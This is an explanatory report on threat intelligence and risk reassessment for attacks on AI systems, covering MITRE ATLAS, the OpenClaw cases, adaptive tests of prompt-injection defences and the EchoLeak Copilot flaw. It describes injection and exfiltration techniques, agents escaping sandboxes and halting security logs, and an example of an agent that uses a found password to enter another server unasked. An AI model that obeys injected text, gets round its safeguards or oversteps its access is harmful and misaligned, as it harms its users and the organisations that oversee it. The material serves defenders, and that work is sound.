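# Threat intelligence and risk reassessment for attacks on AI systems

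## What is attacked, what is reported and what a reassessment changes

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that analysts have collected and interpreted to help defenders decide what to do. It was first developed for ordinary computer networks, and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now want it for their AI systems too. They read about attacks on others and try to judge how likely a similar attack on them is and how much harm it would do. Revising that judgement in response to new information is called risk reassessment.

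Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A SoK for SoCs* that defenders need other people's reports because attackers reuse a method against many targets, while each victim sees only its own case. A company that waits for its own evidence learns about a method only when it is attacked that way.

### Which attacks count

News coverage uses the term "AI attacks" for several different kinds of event. An attacker may target an AI system, for example by adding false records to the data a bank's fraud detector learns from. A criminal may instead use a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails, whose victims need not own any AI system. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, may also attack without its operator's intent. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a piece of software, and the agent might find a password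 in a file and use it to enter another company's server without being told to.

This section covers attacks on AI systems, as distinct from attacks carried out with AI. The two need different remedies. A bank can check the data that feeds its fraud detector, but no change to that detector will stop a well-written phishing email. Even specialist literature mixes the two. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews intelligence about attacks on AI, yet its account of threats begins with phishing, deepfakes and malware that criminals produce with AI. One of its main sources, the AI Incident Database, collects harms that involve AI, whether or not an attack caused them, and includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but that figure is not a count of attacks.

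When someone steals access to a model, the model can be both the target of an attack and a tool for further attacks. A thief who takes a company's key to a paid language model has attacked that company's AI system. If the thief then uses the model to write phishing emails to other people, two reports with quite different headlines may describe the same theft.

### What attackers go after

The model's behaviour is the target with no close counterpart in older computing. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A firm's email assistant might read a message that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant can send mail without approval, the invoices go out even though the attacker never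 logged in to anything. An agent that does damage after reading such text is a victim's compromised system, unlike the agent that found the password.

Models that sort or recognise things have a related weakness. An attacker can build an input that looks ordinary to a person but that the model gets wrong. For example, a few stickers on a road sign can make a car's vision system misread it. Krawczyk and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know. Some have the model's internal parameters and training data, while others can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. A third group builds the input on one model and uses it on another, relying on the similarity between them. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore makes this attack harder but does not rule it out.

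Attackers can also reach a model before anyone uses it, through its training data and files. A spammer can poison a filter that learns from users' reports by repeatedly marking his own messages as legitimate. The same kind of tampering can create a backdoor, where the model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Some model file formats also allow a file to run code on the computer that loads it.

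Some attackers want the model itself. An intruder can steal it by copying the parameter file from a developer's storage. A distillation attack copies the model's abilities without taking the file. For example, a competitor might open thousands of accounts, send a large number of queries in violation of the provider's terms, and train its own model on the answers. The provider's service keeps running throughout, and each query may look like ordinary use.

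Some attackers only want to use a model at someone else's expense. LLMjacking means using a language model or a paid model account without permission, usually through stolen keys or exposed servers. For example, a developer accidentally publishes a key along with some code, a stranger finds it and sells access, and the developer's employer finds out when the bill comes.

Every model runs alongside ordinary software, such as web servers, databases, libraries and login pages. An attacker who exploits a known flaw in the server that hosts a chatbot can copy customers' conversations without knowing anything about machine learning. Attackers can also get in through a supply-chain attack, in which they alter a third party's library, data set or model file at its source and victims install the altered version themselves.

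### Indicators and techniques

A report of an attack can contain two very different kinds of knowledge, indicators and techniques. An indicator is a specific trace, such as a network address or a file's hash (a short string computed from the file's contents). A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an attack, described generally enough for a defender to recognise it in an attack on another victim. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) places techniques between tactics, which describe behaviour broadly, and procedures, which describe it in minute detail.

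Malicious model files show the difference between an indicator and a technique. Drawing on investigations by the security firm ReversingLabs, Krawczyk and colleagues list four malicious files from two repositories on Hugging Face, a public site where people publish models for others to download. They give a hash for each file and one network address associated with the files. One file, from the repository glockr1/ballr7, has a hash that begins 1733506c. The hashes and the address are indicators. The technique is to publish a model file containing code that runs when somebody loads the file.

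A company can search its computers for the hash in minutes, and a match shows that the file is there. Finding no match proves very little, because changing a single byte of the file produces a different hash, and even the two files from glockr1/ballr7 have different hashes. Using knowledge of the technique takes more work, because the company must find out who downloads models, in what formats and onto which machines, but it also covers files that nobody has reported yet. Krawczyk and colleagues hope that hashing methods that give similar files similar codes will allow a search to find altered copies too. Malware analysts already use such methods, but Krawczyk and colleagues leave the design and testing of suitable indicators for models and data sets to future work.

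Johnson and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for threat information that someone has analysed or enriched to provide the context for a decision. By that standard, a list of file hashes becomes intelligence only when an analyst adds what the files do, who is likely to load them and how a defender can stop them.

### How reports travel

Vasan and colleagues trace how information about a hypothetical intrusion passes from the victim to another organisation. An employee opens a PDF attachment, a script in it downloads malware, and the attacker exploits a known flaw in a database service to steal gigabytes of data. The victim's security tools record all this, but the records are full of internal addresses and machine names. Analysts therefore pick out the attacker's traces and the behaviour that other organisations might encounter, describe that behaviour in a shared vocabulary (for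 attacks on AI, the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS supplies one), and remove whatever identifies the victim. The recipient checks that the report is authentic, whether it runs similar systems, and whether its current defences would catch the attack. It also searches its own network for signs that the attacker has already broken in.

Much of this exchange runs through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where organisations in the same sector share information about threats. Financial services and healthcare each have one, according to Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing*. The case for organising by sector is that members tend to run the same types of system, hold the same types of information and face attackers with the same habits. Johnson and colleagues cite the idea that one organisation's detection of a threat can help another prevent it.

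A security alert is a shorter, more public technical notice, usually written for people to read, about a current vulnerability or a way of exploiting it. In the United States, the Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT) long issued the government's alerts, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since taken over its work. ISACs, software makers and commercial security firms also issue alerts. An alert typically names a product and a remedy. Readers have to work out for themselves whether their organisation has the product and how serious a compromise would be.

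### The parts of a risk

Many organisations do that work using the vocabulary of the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), or Special Publication 800-30. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for federal agencies and also offers it to private firms. The guide breaks a risk into parts that an assessor can estimate separately. The email assistant is again the example, this time at an insurance company.

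The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, here a criminal group. NIST has assessors rate a hostile source's capability, intent and targeting, meaning how deliberately it selects this organisation. The threat event is what the source does, here sending the insurer an email with hidden instructions. The vulnerability is the weakness that the event exploits, here the assistant's ability to send messages without a person's approval. NIST adds predisposing conditions, which raise or lower the chance of harm without being flaws. One such condition is that an insurer must read mail from strangers. Vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions together make up most of what people mean by exposure. NIST gives the example of an organisation that runs no database, so attacks on databases pose no risk to it. Impact is the size of the harm, here the loss of customers' medical claims.

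To assess likelihood, the assessor estimates how likely the group is to send such an email within a stated period, then how likely the email is to cause harm once it arrives, and then combines the two. NIST prescribes no formula, so an organisation may use the higher value, the lower value, a weighted average, or only one of the two estimates. If the insurer thinks an attempt is very likely but unlikely to succeed, the same evidence gives a high likelihood when it uses the higher value and a low likelihood when it uses the lower. The assessor then determines risk from the combined likelihood and the impact.

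The guide predates commercial language models, but it fits attacks on AI systems by people well enough. It recognises hostile sources, human error, equipment or software failure, and disasters. These categories fit less well when an agent breaks into a server without being told to. No adversary is behind the break-in, and "software failure" is a poor description of an agent that works as built and pursues its task by a route nobody foresaw.

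### Scheduled and news-driven reassessment

Risk assessments go out of date because systems change and attackers respond to new defences by changing their method, waiting, or moving to a less protected target. NIST lets each organisation decide how often to update its assessment. A scheduled review typically goes through the whole list of risks and compares them with each other, whether or not anything has happened.

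In a reassessment prompted by news, the assessor starts with the narrower question of whether the report changes anything for their own organisation. NIST allows for such targeted assessments and gives a newly discovered vulnerability as one example. The assessor updates only the parts that have changed, unless the change is significant enough to reopen the assessment's purpose and scope. A report of an attack elsewhere may describe an event missing from the assessment, show that a group is more capable than the assessor believed, or reveal losses larger than the assumed impact. It does not change the organisation's own exposure, though it may lead the assessor to discover it. The weakness of this approach is that the most heavily publicised attack gets the attention, and the assessor considers whether another risk deserved it more only at the scheduled review.

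NIST also offers a scale for how seriously to take a threat event, and the grades depend on who has seen or described it.

| Relevance | Ground for the grade |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen the event itself |
| Expected | Its peers or partners have seen it |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it |
| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it |
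| Not applicable | The event depends on technology or conditions that the organisation lacks |

Suppose two companies learn of a malicious model file at a partner firm. The first, whose engineers download models every week, would raise the event to "expected" and look at how those engineers work. The second, which loads no model files and only queries a provider's model, could mark the event "not applicable" and keep it on a list for the next review. How much the first company should raise the likelihood is a separate calculation that depends on how closely it resembles the partner firm.

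The scale ranks events, but NIST lets each organisation decide which ones to include in its assessment. An organisation may include only events that it or its peers have observed, or all possible events. When a likelihood is uncertain, an assessor may assume the worst, or may assume that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. These choices are hard for AI systems because researchers have demonstrated many attacks in laboratories, which shows that the attacks can work but not that anyone has used them outside the laboratory.

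Practitioners disagree about what to change after a report of an attack on someone else's AI system. Some argue that such reports should determine what to work on first, because what attackers have done is the best evidence of what they will do next. Others would prioritize the weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated, whether or not an attack has been reported, because by the time a report appears, someone has already been harmed. Still others would change little that is specific to AI, because they see most of these attacks as ordinary intrusions that ordinary security measures can already address.

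## The case for defending against reported attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, is the best-known advocate of basing security priorities on what attackers have already done. It calls this threat-informed defence, and private companies fund research on it at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) describes how the Center applies the approach to AI. The Center's researchers share new information about attacks, work out how to imitate them in tests, and recommend ways to stop them.

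A security team with limited time and money can fix only some of its weaknesses, so it has to guess which ones attackers will use. Attackers tend to repeat themselves, because a method that worked on one company takes little effort to try on the next, while a new method takes time to develop and may fail. A thief who has learned to find model keys in published code, for example, will probably keep searching there. By this argument, recent attacks are a better guide to future ones than a list of everything that could go wrong. In its investigation of an agent called OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) argues that focusing on the most frequent techniques lets defenders "prioritize the most likely vulnerabilities".

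MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, describes how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. The October 2026 edition covers 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A bank can look up the groups that steal from banks, see which techniques they have used, and check its defences against those first.

### How few known flaws attackers use

The best numbers supporting the argument come from ordinary software. A reported flaw in a product usually receives a public identifier, called a CVE number. Since November 2021 CISA has also kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists only flaws that attackers have used, whatever their severity. Readers often mistake it for a list of the most severe flaws, as runZero's *KEVology* points out.

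The list is short, with 1,726 entries on 26 September 2026 according to GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities. Quinn's *Zero-Day Pressure Mounts as Newly Exploited Flaws Jump 20%* reports 245 additions in 2025 and a total of 1,484 at the end of that year, so the list grew about as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The security company Aviatrix calculates that the entries amount to about 0.8% of all the flaws published over the same period. Yet Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* found that 96.2% of the organisations studied had at least one listed flaw open, although listed flaws made up only about 1% of all their open flaws.

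The share of flaws that attackers exploit is larger than 0.8%, because CISA's list is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reported 4,599 entries in a similar catalogue kept by the private firm VulnCheck, against 1,513 in CISA's. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found a larger gap, with 94% of the flaws that show signs of exploitation missing from CISA's list. It also found that the list contains 0.5% of all published flaws. If that 0.5% makes up the remaining 6% of exploited flaws, attackers have exploited roughly 8% of published flaws. Even on that estimate, a team that treats all published flaws as equally urgent will spend most of its time on the more than 90% that show no sign of exploitation.

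Forecasts of exploitation have been disappointing. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined the scores that the flaws in CISA's catalogue had received before CISA listed them. Fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50%, and 22.4% had no score at all before anyone knew that attackers had exploited them. A team that patched only flaws above that threshold would have missed most of them. A lower threshold would have caught more but required more patching. Waiting for evidence also has a drawback, since each of these flaws had to be used against somebody before it could appear on the list.

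CISA itself no longer relies on evidence of exploitation alone. In June 2026 it issued a directive to federal civilian agencies that replaced the one behind the original catalogue, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. Agencies must now consider four things about a flaw:

- whether the affected system is reachable from the internet
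- whether the flaw is in the catalogue
- whether an attacker can fully automate its exploitation
- how much control the attacker would gain

If every answer points to higher risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether an intruder has already used it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that when CISA tried the rules on one large agency's flaws, only 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. CISA officials justified the change by saying "defenders are already struggling to keep up", and cited a Verizon survey in which organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

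One example is a flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which companies use to control who may join a network. CISA added it to the catalogue on 16 September 2026 after finding evidence of attacks, and gave agencies until 19 September to fix systems exposed to the internet, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*. Agencies without the product did not have to act. Cisco told customers who suspected a break-in to check logs stored off the device, because an intruder with full control could have deleted the ones on it.

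A company that runs AI systems can use the catalogue for the web servers, databases and libraries around a model. It helps much less with attacks on the model's behaviour. Neither a hidden instruction in an email nor a stolen key has a CVE number. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA acknowledges a similar gap on ordinary networks, where intruders who are already inside mostly use valid passwords and badly configured systems. To apply the same reasoning to these attacks, defenders need a catalogue of techniques.

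### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft built with 12 industry and academic research groups. According to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Valuta*, the matrix started with weaknesses and attacker behaviour that MITRE and Microsoft had confirmed would work against machine-learning systems in commercial use. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021.

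The catalogue has four main parts. Tactics are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. Techniques are the methods for reaching those goals, and many have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations are defences, which ATLAS links to the techniques they counter. Case studies describe particular attacks as a sequence of techniques. MITRE lays the tactics out as columns, from early reconnaissance to final damage, with the techniques underneath. Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder trying to reach a model behaves much like any other intruder. The two new tactics are "AI Model Access", which covers how an attacker gets to query or copy a model, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model.

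An early case shows why the new columns are useful. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* retells how Microsoft's own testers in 2020 attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy. They searched for inputs that the copy got wrong and used them to make the real model approve requests that it should have refused. ATLAS lists building a copy of a model as "Create Proxy AI Model", a technique that has no entry in ATT&CK. A company with a similar approval system can use the case to ask whether it would notice somebody sending thousands of odd queries.

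The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. The newest counts, in EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, are 16 tactics, 178 techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. The 178 appear to include sub-techniques, since the May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques. The table counts techniques and sub-techniques together so that the releases are comparable.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
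|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 57 |
| Newest count | 16 | 178 | 68 |

ATLAS is useful partly because it gives companies shared names for attacks. If two companies both report "AI Agent Context Poisoning", a third can tell that they met the same problem, even if one would otherwise have called it a memory attack and the other a persistent prompt injection. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without shared terms often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checklist. Rubinlake warns that ATLAS can also become a checklist if a team ticks off techniques without asking how its own system handles data and permissions.

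### The maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE added a field called "technique maturity", which grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. A technique is "feasible" if someone has shown it works in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic AI system. It is "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

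The distinction between "demonstrated" and "realized" attacks matters most to those who want to prioritize reported attacks, because only an incident shows that an attacker thought the technique was worth the effort.

### How MITRE coded the OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read messages, browse the web and run commands on its user's computer with little supervision. Users extend it with "skills", small packages that other people write and share. On 9 February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of four cases, which it dated between 25 January and 3 February.

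In the earliest case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords and keys for connected services in the agent's configuration file. The researcher also got the agent to run its skills by typing requests into the chat window, and in the same way gained full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran.

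A day later, researchers published a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. It contained a hidden prompt that could run any code on a user's machine. The researchers exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

In the 1 February case, the victim only had to click a link. The malicious page it opened sent commands to the OpenClaw program on the victim's computer. Those commands changed the agent's settings so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation and could run commands outside its sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-25253.

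In the last case, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page, using text that imitated the special markers that control the model. When the agent, OpenClaw, read the page, it ran a script without telling its user. The script planted further instructions in the agent's future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

An analyst codes a case by breaking the account into steps, asking what the attacker gained from each, and looking for a technique that describes how they gained it. The one-click attack is the easiest to follow because its steps closely match entries in MITRE's table.

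| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicked a link to a malicious page | Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| The page switched off the agent's request for confirmation | Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| The agent ran commands outside its sandbox | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host |

MITRE graded all three techniques "demonstrated", but its table listed the mitigations for each as "Still Under Investigation". A reader in February 2026 could therefore learn how the attack worked but not yet what MITRE recommended against it. For prompt injection, the table did list mitigations, including filtering the model's inputs and outputs and restricting the tools that an agent may use on untrusted data.

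Coding a reported attack takes judgement, and even a careful analyst has only what the report contains. A poisoned skill, for example, arrives as a supply-chain attack and works as a prompt injection, so an analyst who recorded only one would omit either how the attack arrived or how it worked. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) measured a related problem in software that extracts ATT&CK techniques from written reports. Combining several reports on the same campaign improved the coverage of techniques by about 26% over single reports. A third of the software's misclassifications confused techniques with similar meanings.

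After coding the four cases, MITRE combined them in one graph and looked for techniques that several attack paths shared. These included direct prompt injection, which comes through the chat, and indirect prompt injection, which comes through something the agent reads, such as a web page. Getting the agent to use its tools and changing its configuration also recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the shared steps "chokepoint techniques". Four cases were thus enough to suggest where to start with threat-informed defence. If a company stops its agent from running commands after reading an untrusted page, it blocks the HiddenLayer attack and any future attack that needs the same step, whatever the page contains.

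A company still has to check that its defence covers the whole technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) separates a technique from its "implementations", the distinct ways of carrying it out, and measures how many of them a defender can see. It developed the measure for ATT&CK, but the same problem could arise with AI agents. A company might filter hidden instructions out of email and mark prompt injection as covered, but never inspect the web pages its agent reads.

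### What the 2026 Secure AI release added

Much of the recent growth of ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project the Center started with some of its members in 2024. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project's latest phase had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, with particular attention to agents and language models. The 16 contributors included JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Siemens and Verizon.

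Some of the changes make the catalogue quicker and easier for defenders to use. MITRE moved to monthly releases and counted the OpenClaw investigation as the first of a series of rapid reports. The website gained a filter for the maturity grades, so users can now hide techniques that no attacker has used in a known incident. The team also wrote scripts that imitate a prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with a choice of models, and planned to release them publicly. A company that ran such a test on its own chatbot would learn more about its exposure than it would from another report of an attack elsewhere. The Center also runs an AI Incident Sharing scheme, through which organisations can report attacks anonymously.

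### Demonstrations in a catalogue of attacks

The main objection to using ATLAS in this way is that much of it records the work of researchers, including all four OpenClaw cases and the Microsoft case of 2020. MITRE acknowledges this. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, describes ATLAS as a record of real attacks and of realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. But the distinction is easily lost. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* calls the four OpenClaw cases "confirmed attack cases". CyberDefenders calls all 57 case studies in the May release real attacks, though its article opens with Microsoft's test of its own model.

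The objection matters because the argument for threat-informed defence depends on attackers reusing techniques, and researchers choose techniques for different reasons than criminals do. A researcher gains from finding something new in a widely discussed product, as OpenClaw was in early 2026, while a criminal may do better with a stolen password. The techniques that recur across MITRE's four research cases from ten days show what several skilled people found easiest to do to OpenClaw. That is useful to know, but it is weak evidence of what criminals will do, and MITRE goes too far when it treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood".

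A defender of ATLAS can reply that criminals soon used one of these routes. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on malicious OpenClaw skills that spread Atomic, a program that steals data from Macs. A company that had dismissed the poisoned skill as a researcher's trick would have been wrong. The example supports keeping demonstrations in the catalogue. It supports less strongly the claim that observed attacks should set priorities, because the useful warning came from researchers' demonstration of the weakness.

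The maturity grades address the part of the objection about labelling, because anyone who wants only the behaviour of real attackers can filter by grade. In the OpenClaw table, MITRE graded most of the techniques "demonstrated". The exceptions include the compromise of AI software through its supply chain and the theft of data through an agent's tools, both of which it graded "realized".

The grades help much less in estimating likelihood. MITRE grades a technique across all AI systems, so "realized" in the OpenClaw table does not mean that anyone has used the technique against OpenClaw. A technique that one group used in a single incident gets the same top grade as one that criminals use every day. A technique may also stay at "demonstrated" because its victims never noticed or reported it.

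Readers also cannot tell from ATLAS what share of the available techniques attackers use. The argument about software flaws was persuasive because CISA's catalogue can be compared with a list of all published flaws, and the comparison shows that attackers leave most of them alone. No such list exists for techniques against AI. Researchers and analysts add a technique to ATLAS when they find it worth documenting, so the share of "realized" entries depends partly on how many demonstrations they choose to include.

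The grades can still help the insurer with the email assistant decide what to defend first. Theft of data through an agent's tools is "realized", so it fits NIST's "anticipated" level, where a trusted source has reported the event. Escape from the sandbox is only "demonstrated" and would rank lower, at "predicted" or "possible". If the assistant can send mail but cannot run commands, the insurer should secure the mail first. If it can do both, the grades still favour that order, but the insurer would have to weigh them against the greater damage an attacker could do with full control of the machine.

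## The case for acting before any attack is reported

Some security specialists would defend against a weakness once someone shows it can be exploited, before any criminal uses it. They argue that a weakness in one language model usually exists in other models and agents of the same design. An attacker who exploits it may leave no trace the owner would notice, and attackers do not publish their attacks. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

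The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, set out its position on prompt injection on 8 December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A badly written site builds a database command out of whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

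Language models have no such remedy. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour the instructions or by marking which parts are only data. But David C thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", because the models are "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that someone will mislead the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

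He also compares prompt injection to attacks on website databases, which began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins before safer habits spread. If developers now add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection, he writes, "a similar wave of breaches may follow". The comparison favours acting early, although early action achieves less against prompt injection, because companies can only make an attack less likely or less damaging, whereas website owners could remove the weakness.

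### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A company could wait for reports if it could buy a filter that reliably stopped prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are requests that a user designs to make a model break its own rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues objected that the developers had mostly tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence, whereas a real attacker who fails at first will try something else.

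The researchers therefore used four methods that learn from failure. One uses the model's internal calculations to find changes to a prompt that bring it closer to success. Another trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that work. A third produces many versions of an attack, keeps the best and varies those again. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks.

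| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Checks the input with a separate detection model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

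The fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. People were better attackers than the automated search, which succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of tasks. Between them, the human participants solved every task in that set.

These rates do not predict how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, access to the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing an insurance company would not see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers, but their results make it hard to argue that a company can ignore a demonstrated weakness because it has installed a filter.

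More recent tests suggest that the weakness is widespread but uneven. In October 2026 Clubic, a French technology site, reported results from Lakera, a subsidiary of the security company Check Point. Lakera sent about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models. About 8.3% of the requests succeeded against the best model and 62% against the worst. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The gap between the models means that a company can lower its risk by choosing a more resistant one.

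### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented case of a serious weakness with no known victim. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by finding relevant emails, files and chats and passing them to a language model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security made Copilot leak this data just by sending an employee an email.

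The email contained instructions worded as if for its recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions. It then put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server. The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click on anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions, its rule that removed outside links and its list of sites from which images could load.

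Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had finished the repair. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2025-32711, covers Microsoft's product and not the general weakness of language models. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

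Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. Three days after the announcement, CISA listed no exploitation, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and rated its technical impact as "total". The GCVE record includes this assessment. A flaw can therefore be severe and easy to repeat without qualifying for CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, and report that no criminal is known to have used it.

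Customers who read the announcement on 11 June had nothing to install, because Microsoft had fixed the problem on its own servers. They could reasonably conclude that this particular attack would no longer work, but they had to rely largely on Microsoft's word about whether anyone had used it earlier. They also learned that their companies had probably been at risk for months, and Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack. However, Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so a company that had limited its employees' access to files would have had less data at risk.

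The announcement also mattered to companies that did not use Copilot. Ravia attributed the attack to "general design flaws" that other assistants share. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but independent observers had seen the pattern before. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already found in "a dozen different products". One of them was Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw that let a malicious email make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim reported EchoLeak. Customers who had read about it had good reason to expect another.

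In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed another flaw, SearchLeak. The Next Web reported that it could have let an attacker take emails and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft again told customers, in *CVE-2026-42824*, that they did not need to do anything. In August 2026 a researcher at Adversa showed that a web page with encrypted instructions could make xAI's assistant Grok give away users' chats. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) adds that the same method had bypassed safety rules in Google's Gemini.

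The general weakness carries over from one product to another much better than the exact attack route. Varonis found another flaw, CoSnitch, that let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. According to the United Nations University, it affected the consumer version of Copilot but not the business version. A company that hears of a flaw in someone else's assistant should therefore ask how a stranger's text could reach its own assistant and what data could leave it, because the company may learn very little from copying the reported attack.

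### What a lack of reports can prove

EchoLeak also shows why a victim might never report an attack. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so its answer didn't reveal the cause. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the data left from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's browser and company computers might therefore have no record of the transfer.

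An attacker may even use a company's own AI agents to interfere with its security logs. A Check Point executive told Clubic about a company that used agents to look for attacks in those logs. He said intruders hid an instruction in the data the agents read, logging of the intruders' activity stopped, and the agents later received a message to resume. He did not name the company and Clubic cites no other evidence, so the story is weak evidence that this happens often. It does show that a company should not let the system that reads untrusted text also control its logs.

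David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may appear in the logs. Many customers of a hosted assistant cannot keep these logs themselves and depend on the provider to do it.

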